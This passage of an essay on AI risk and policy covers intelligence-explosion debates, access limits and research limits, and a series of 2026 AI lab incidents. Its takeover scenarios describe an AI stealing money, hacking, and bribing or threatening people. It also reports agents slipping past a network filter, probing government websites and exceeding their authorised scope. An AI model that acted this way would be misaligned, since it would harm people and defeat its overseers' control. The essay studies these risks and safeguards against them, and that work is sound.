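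The history of AI since 2008 mostly supports Hanson on this point, because frontier AI has not been a basement project. Chan and colleagues note that frontier companies are spending more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. They also cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

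But if progress ran at ten times its present speed and competitors still took four months to catch up, the leader would be ahead by more than three years of progress at today's pace. Competitors might also copy faster, especially if they had good AI researchers of their own. Yudkowsky's conclusion could still be right even if he was wrong about the size of the project, because one very large company is tiny compared with the world economy.

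The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revived the older picture in a 2025 essay about a "brain in a box in a basement". He doubts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and expects it to come from a different kind of AI that learns more as a brain does. The brain shows that a learning system can be extremely capable without a data centre. Byrnes thinks that once somebody finds the right method, getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to a superintelligent one might take no more than 30 person-years of work, and that matching a person might take only about one chip. Most of the gain in capability would come from the discovery itself, so the argument doesn't depend on the AI improving itself.

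The brain is good evidence that such a method is possible, but much weaker evidence that a small team will find it soon or that a first attempt would work nearly as well as evolution's. But if Byrnes is right, statistics about the present AI industry would give very little warning.

One critic objected that even a superintelligence would depend on human logistics for a year or more, because it couldn't develop advanced nanotechnology without experiments. A violent takeover before then would destroy the trade that supplied its chips and robots. The critic suggested that an AI that took over before automating the economy might need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could sustain robot production.

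Byrnes replied that the AI could use people in the meantime. It could earn or steal large sums within weeks, break into computers, and get people to do what it wanted by hiring, bribing, tricking or threatening them. He also offered a thought experiment in which all humans are dead and one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, runs on a single chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from abandoned buildings, and each set would run another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last 30 years, so the copies would have time to learn to make chips. They could use methods that are too slow for today's industry but much simpler to set up.

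The critic first objected that the power grid would collapse within days, then accepted that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild "painfully and slowly". This is a significant concession about whether AI could survive, but it does little to show that AI could defeat humanity, since the thought experiment begins after everyone is dead. The objection about time also still stands. If an AI has to work through existing industry for a year or more, people have that long to catch it.

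Byrnes also asks why an AI could not take control as Stalin did, with no more than human intelligence. Stalin is a better example of reach than of ability, because he already held a powerful party office, spent years building alliances, and took over a state and industry that other people had created.

### Ability and access as complements

A formula can illustrate how much ability and access could strengthen each other. The numbers are invented. Suppose that both start at 1 and count equally, and that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, as in the earlier example of compute and labour. The size of the effect an AI can have is then:

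Effect = 2 × ability × access ÷ (ability + access)

| Change | Size of the effect |
|---|---|
| Ability rises tenfold, access stays the same | 1.8 times |
| Access rises tenfold, ability stays the same | 1.8 times |
| Ability rises tenfold, and this raises access 3.2 times | 4.8 times |
| Both rise tenfold | 10 times |

Increasing only a system's ability or only its access soon adds little, because the other limits its effect. Ten times the access multiplies a system's effect by 1.8, but by 5.5 if the system is already ten times as able. The same permission could therefore be fairly safe to give this year's model but dangerous to give a more capable one next year.

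The third row represents a system that uses its new ability to gain some of the access it lacks. People who fear self-improvement and people who fear reach disagree mainly about how much access a system can gain this way. If it can gain none, the result is 1.8. If its access always rises in step with its ability, the result is 10, and limits on access would achieve very little.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against using any single equation of this sort for every kind of catastrophe. This one has three faults. It gives an isolated system no effect, as a simple multiplication would, and it treats helpful and harmful effects alike. It also describes a system acting on its own, whereas in cases of misuse a person may supply the plan and the access.

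One suggestion is to compare what AI systems can do with people's ability to understand, restrict and interrupt them. The gap widens if the systems' capabilities grow faster than that ability. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so the comparison helps organise questions but doesn't measure the gap. The gap may already be dangerous even if it stays constant, or may still leave a safe margin as it widens.

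Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the risk, and ability and reach combine differently in each. First, AI could create threats faster than society could adapt. Attackers and defenders might speed up together in computer security, but probably not in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. An attacker might therefore need very little physical reach, while the defenders would need a great deal.

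Second, people could lose control of the systems. As people did less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and might lose the expertise to fix them. Misaligned systems could then use their reach within the laboratory to "poison" the development of their successors, or escape and use their reach over the wider internet to form networks of agents that were hard to remove.

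Third, an explosion could destroy the checks that stop any one group from gaining too much power. These checks work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. A state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one. People with secret access to the best systems might use them to manipulate important decision-makers. A government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. The AI might do exactly what its owners asked, and they would already have much of the reach it needed.

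Chan and colleagues also give reasons why these dangers might not arrive so suddenly. AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it is superhuman in general. New technology would still require slow experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval. AI could also speed up safety research, and competitors might obtain similar systems quickly enough to keep one another in check.

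These delays would help least if governments acted on their expectations. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could give a rival reason to threaten or launch a pre-emptive attack. The rival would only have to believe that an intelligence explosion was coming, so a war could begin even if diminishing returns or a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion.

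## What limits on access and limits on AI research can each prevent

People who want to reduce the danger can limit both AI agents' access and AI research, but the two kinds of limit prevent different disasters and fail for different reasons. A spending limit on a payment agent doesn't slow an AI laboratory, and agents already at work keep their permissions when AI research halts.

### Three degrees of loss of control

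The most detailed plan for limiting access is the *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. They distinguish three degrees:

- A deviation does some harm and is easy to contain. For example, an agent that was supposed only to find the cheapest eggs bought a dozen for $31 without asking.
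- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

A deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, which is a US government threshold for national-level cyberattacks, adjusted for inflation. Knight Capital's $460 million loss would have counted as a deviation if an AI system had caused it. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded loss of control and four were strict loss of control.

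The distinction is useful, but money is a crude way to draw it. In one scenario, Stix and colleagues assume that an email assistant makes people distrust one another and gives an extra 1% of American adults an anxiety disorder. They put the medical costs at $6.3 billion a year and classify the scenario as bounded loss of control. They also use the same estimate for how severe an event is and how long it lasts, so their graph can't distinguish a huge but brief disaster from a smaller permanent one. They exclude permanent disempowerment from their scope.

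### Why they limit access and not ability

Stix and colleagues would ideally set limits on dangerous abilities, but they think nobody knows enough to do this yet. Researchers disagree about which abilities could cause loss of control, including whether a system would need to copy itself. They also don't know what level of each ability would be dangerous, or how several moderate abilities might combine. A bank doesn't need to answer these questions to decide whether an agent may send payments.

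The Playbook therefore focuses on a system's deployment context, its affordances (access) and its permissions. The context is where the system is used and what it is used for. An army that uses AI to transcribe old documents takes much less risk than one that uses it to select targets. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research among the high-stakes contexts, and would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

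For any other use, they recommend working out how a failure could spread to connected systems, removing all access and permissions the task doesn't need, and narrowing the rest. Their example is an email assistant, but the same steps work for an agent that pays invoices.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a furniture maker wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Its managers would first ask what a failure could damage. A wrong payment would mostly hurt the furniture maker itself. At a company that settles payments for thousands of other firms, the same error could leave many of them short of cash, so managers there should treat the use as high-stakes.

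The proposed agent has access to the company's inbox, its accounts, the bank's payment system and the open internet. It has permission to read messages, change suppliers' bank details and release payments. The agent doesn't need the internet, because staff can give it any information it lacks. It doesn't need to change bank details either, and a fraudster could exploit that permission. The managers should remove both.

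Managers can then narrow the agent's remaining access. For example, they could let it read a folder of invoices instead of the whole inbox. They could also let it pay only suppliers that staff had approved, up to $5,000 per invoice and $50,000 a day, with a clerk approving anything larger. Under these hypothetical limits, the agent could misspend at most $50,000 a day without a clerk's approval, whether it misread an invoice, fell for a fake one or was trying to steal. The main attraction of this approach is that managers don't have to predict how the agent will fail. The bank should enforce the daily limit, since a capable agent might alter one stored on a computer it could reach.

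The managers must also decide whether the agent may request more permissions. Such requests can be useful, but a busy clerk may grant them without much thought, and a more capable system might be very persuasive. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the whole review when a more capable model replaces the old one.

The email example leaves out attackers who take over an agent by hiding instructions in a message. An invoice agent would also need protection against this, because anyone can send it an invoice.

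### Whether people can withhold power from a capable system

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, give a more general reason to concentrate on access. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, and argue that power is what matters for safety. As Kapoor explained on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, even capable systems gain real-world power only through human and institutional choices, which means people can withhold that power.

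Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. They think institutions and regulations will keep its use in safety-critical work decades behind what is technically possible. They favour familiar engineering precautions, such as giving each system the fewest privileges it needs and installing circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. They would also rather make society resilient than try to stop AI from spreading.

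If they are right, an intelligence explosion would matter much less, because a laboratory that produced an extraordinarily able system would still have to persuade banks, hospitals and armies to use it. But in the full essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios and therefore see no need to look further ahead. Their argument is good evidence about how ordinary institutions adopt technology, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI research accelerated sharply, because they assume that it won't.

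*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an online forum, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a gradual start doesn't make AI similar to earlier technologies. It also disputes the claim that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. Disconnecting Anthropic's models from the internet would have prevented their break-ins, but OpenAI's agents found another way online within days of losing access. Withholding power from a system that can break through barriers is a technical problem as well as an institutional choice.

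### Why limits on access may not last

Stix and colleagues themselves doubt that limits on access will hold in the long run. Every restriction makes a system less useful, so a company that grants more permissions may outperform a cautious competitor. More capable systems may also persuade people to grant them access, or take it without asking. Stix and colleagues therefore expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, enough ability, access and permissions to cause loss of control if something goes wrong.

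The trigger could be misaligned goals or a malfunction. Some older language models, for example, malfunctioned when asked about a rare string of characters and explained the word "distribute" instead. Even if researchers solved alignment, nobody could prove that a system would never malfunction. Stix and colleagues conclude that in a state of vulnerability "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and that society would be highly likely to face a loss of control at some point.

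This conclusion depends on how often malfunctions would lead to catastrophe, which they don't estimate. A constant 1% chance each year would add up to about 63% over a century, but a 0.01% chance would add up to only 1%. The argument from malfunctions is also more convincing for bounded loss of control than for strict loss of control. A random fault could release thousands of payments or open circuit breakers, but Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that human extinction could not happen by accident.

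Stix and colleagues advise staying out of this state if possible. If society reaches it anyway, they recommend testing, monitoring and emergency plans to hold off a disaster indefinitely. They are probably right that competition will widen AI's access, but that is a reason to make limits compulsory across an industry, so that no company loses business by obeying them.

### Proposals for limiting AI research

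Chan and colleagues propose that governments prepare to slow or constrain automated AI research before an intelligence explosion begins, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow afterwards. Governments would first need to know what is happening inside AI companies, which use new systems internally before anyone else sees them. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what companies must report.

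Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI systems do, how fast algorithms are improving and what incidents have occurred. Companies would also report how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Today's forecasts are so uncertain because this information is missing. Independent inspectors could work inside the laboratories, much as US nuclear inspectors do at power stations. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and one of Chan's co-authors, compares similar proposals from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, to building a vehicle's pedals and sensing systems. Reporting doesn't prevent any disaster by itself, but without it governments would have to guess when to slow down.

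Governments could also let companies continue only under certain conditions, such as monitoring their research agents properly, consulting more widely or keeping the growth in capability below some limit for a given period. Under Chan and colleagues' average estimates, software efficiency would double nine times in about 17 months after full automation. A rule that held companies to the present pace of one doubling every 4.5 months would extend this to about 40 months. Almost two extra years would be valuable, but regulators would need a measure of efficiency that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

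Another proposal would require companies to run some tests and research agents on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. This mainly limits the agents' reach. The research could continue, so a company might still produce a much more capable system on the isolated network and then decide to connect it.

The most ambitious option is an agreement between companies or countries to control the pace of AI progress. It would directly address the fear that cautious developers will lose to reckless ones, but compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would also have to know what its computers were doing, because research agents may run on the same chips as the models that serve customers. An important improvement might be only a small change to the code. And if everyone else slowed down, a company that secretly continued would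 gain an even larger advantage.

Chan and colleagues recommend more work on verification and procedures for pausing particular research workloads at data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing every company except one it favoured. Slowing research might also delay medical cures.

Clymer and colleagues recommend a more modest set of safeguards that would let automated research go ahead:

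- Developers understand the important details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when agents do the work.
- Developers can detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
- Developers quickly tell their governments about catastrophic risks that emerge from the research.
- Developers have security strong enough to stop people from stealing a dangerous model and to stop the model from copying itself out.

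The safeguards against misuse and theft limit the reach of agents within the laboratory. The paper came out of a workshop with 20 participants, and its thresholds are not binding. According to the paper, most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, which is longer than some forecasts of the time until AI research is automated.

In 2024, international scientists proposed a simpler rule: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has clearly defined meaningful approval. A manager who approved a thousand changes a day, most without understanding them, would satisfy the rule's wording but provide very little protection.

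All these proposals share a weakness, because even a complete, verified halt to AI research would leave today's agents with all their current permissions, and companies could keep connecting them to new systems. A halt would not prevent a bank's agent from repeating Knight's mistake, or a government from using existing models to attack a power grid.

### The thresholds in company rules

The leading AI companies already have rules that are supposed to require stronger precautions as their systems become more capable. According to Stix and colleagues, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research in 2025 was a system able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Google DeepMind's was a system that people had already used to speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate.

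A company could in principle cross Anthropic's threshold before research sped up at all, but it could recognise that it had crossed Google DeepMind's only after the acceleration had begun. That warning might come late if each round of improvement was shorter than the last.

A threshold also prevents nothing unless the company acts when its model crosses it. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* notes that Anthropic once pledged to pause in certain circumstances but retreated from that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world would be less safe if one laboratory stopped while its rivals raced ahead. This is a serious argument, but every laboratory can make it, and none will stop if they all do.

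OpenAI's threshold for hacking ability led it to slow one of its models. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out a "critical" level of ability in Astra, then its next model. TNW, citing Axios, reports that this was possibly the first time a leading laboratory had done this because of cyber risk.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic restricted in 2026

OpenAI had earlier paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The model had failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught, and its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions.

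OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face attack, pausing deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold and kept many projects involving Astra or hacking paused until they met a tougher security standard.

The two-week pause lasted only about a tenth of the time software efficiency currently takes to double, so the pause itself can hardly have slowed AI progress. OpenAI stopped research mainly to limit the reach of its research agents. *Path to Astra* explains that the company used the time to strengthen its training systems, including isolation, network controls and monitoring.

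The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When it flags something suspicious, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This should be fast enough to interrupt an operation like the Hugging Face attack, which lasted days. It would be less useful against a fast financial failure, since Knight lost around $300 million in 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, an expense competitors could avoid by monitoring less.

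OpenAI also restricted the finished model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that most customers would not get the model's strongest hacking features. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. If the safeguards flag an action in ChatGPT, the user may have to review it, but if a program is using the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

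The problem continued despite the stronger controls. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

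Anthropic was more reluctant to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company thought no pause on its most capable models would be necessary if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

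| Measure | Effect on reach | Effect on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | Gave staff time to improve isolation | Very small delay |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest planned run | Little direct effect | Delayed one major run |
| Monitoring of tool use | Lets staff cut off an agent | Extra computing cost |
| Restricted hacking features in Astra | Limits what most customers and their agents can do | Little direct effect |
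| OpenAI's September pause | Stops its most capable models from using tools | Potentially large if it lasts |
| Anthropic's halted tests and environments | Fewer chances to reach real systems | Delayed some training |

Most of these measures limit the AI's reach, and several do so inside the company. They also depend on the companies' own decisions and reports. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, quoted by tbreak, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. The pauses show that a leading company will accept some delay after a serious incident, but they are weak evidence that it would accept a long delay while a competitor was catching up.

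### Applying the limits to the main scenarios

Limits on access would be most useful against accidents. An automatic limit on Knight's positions would have prevented most of its losses, while no restriction on AI research would have reduced them. Access limits would also help if an intelligence explosion suddenly improved models already in wide use, as long as each new model had to requalify for its permissions.

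Limits on access would do much less to stop the people who control that access. A government that wanted to use AI to seize power would give its systems whatever permissions they needed. Limits on AI research could keep such a government from gaining a decisive lead, but only if someone could impose them on it or on the laboratory supplying it.

In *AI 2027*, restrictions at banks and power companies would come too late to affect the decisive choice about Agent-4. Slowing research at that point could prevent the disaster. Removing the agent's permission to design its successor might also prevent it, and would limit both access and research.

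Gradual disempowerment is harder to prevent with either kind of limit. To limit access, employers and governments would have to refuse a great many uses of AI that are each sensible on their own, while a limit on research would have to stop developers before their systems could replace most workers. Fewer people would have to agree to the limit on research, but they would give up many of the benefits they are building AI to get.

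An AI laboratory faces a smaller version of the same choice. If it stops its agents from launching training runs, changing data or reading the code for safety tests, they have less opportunity to sabotage a successor. But they also become less useful as researchers, so the laboratory gains less speed from them than it hoped.
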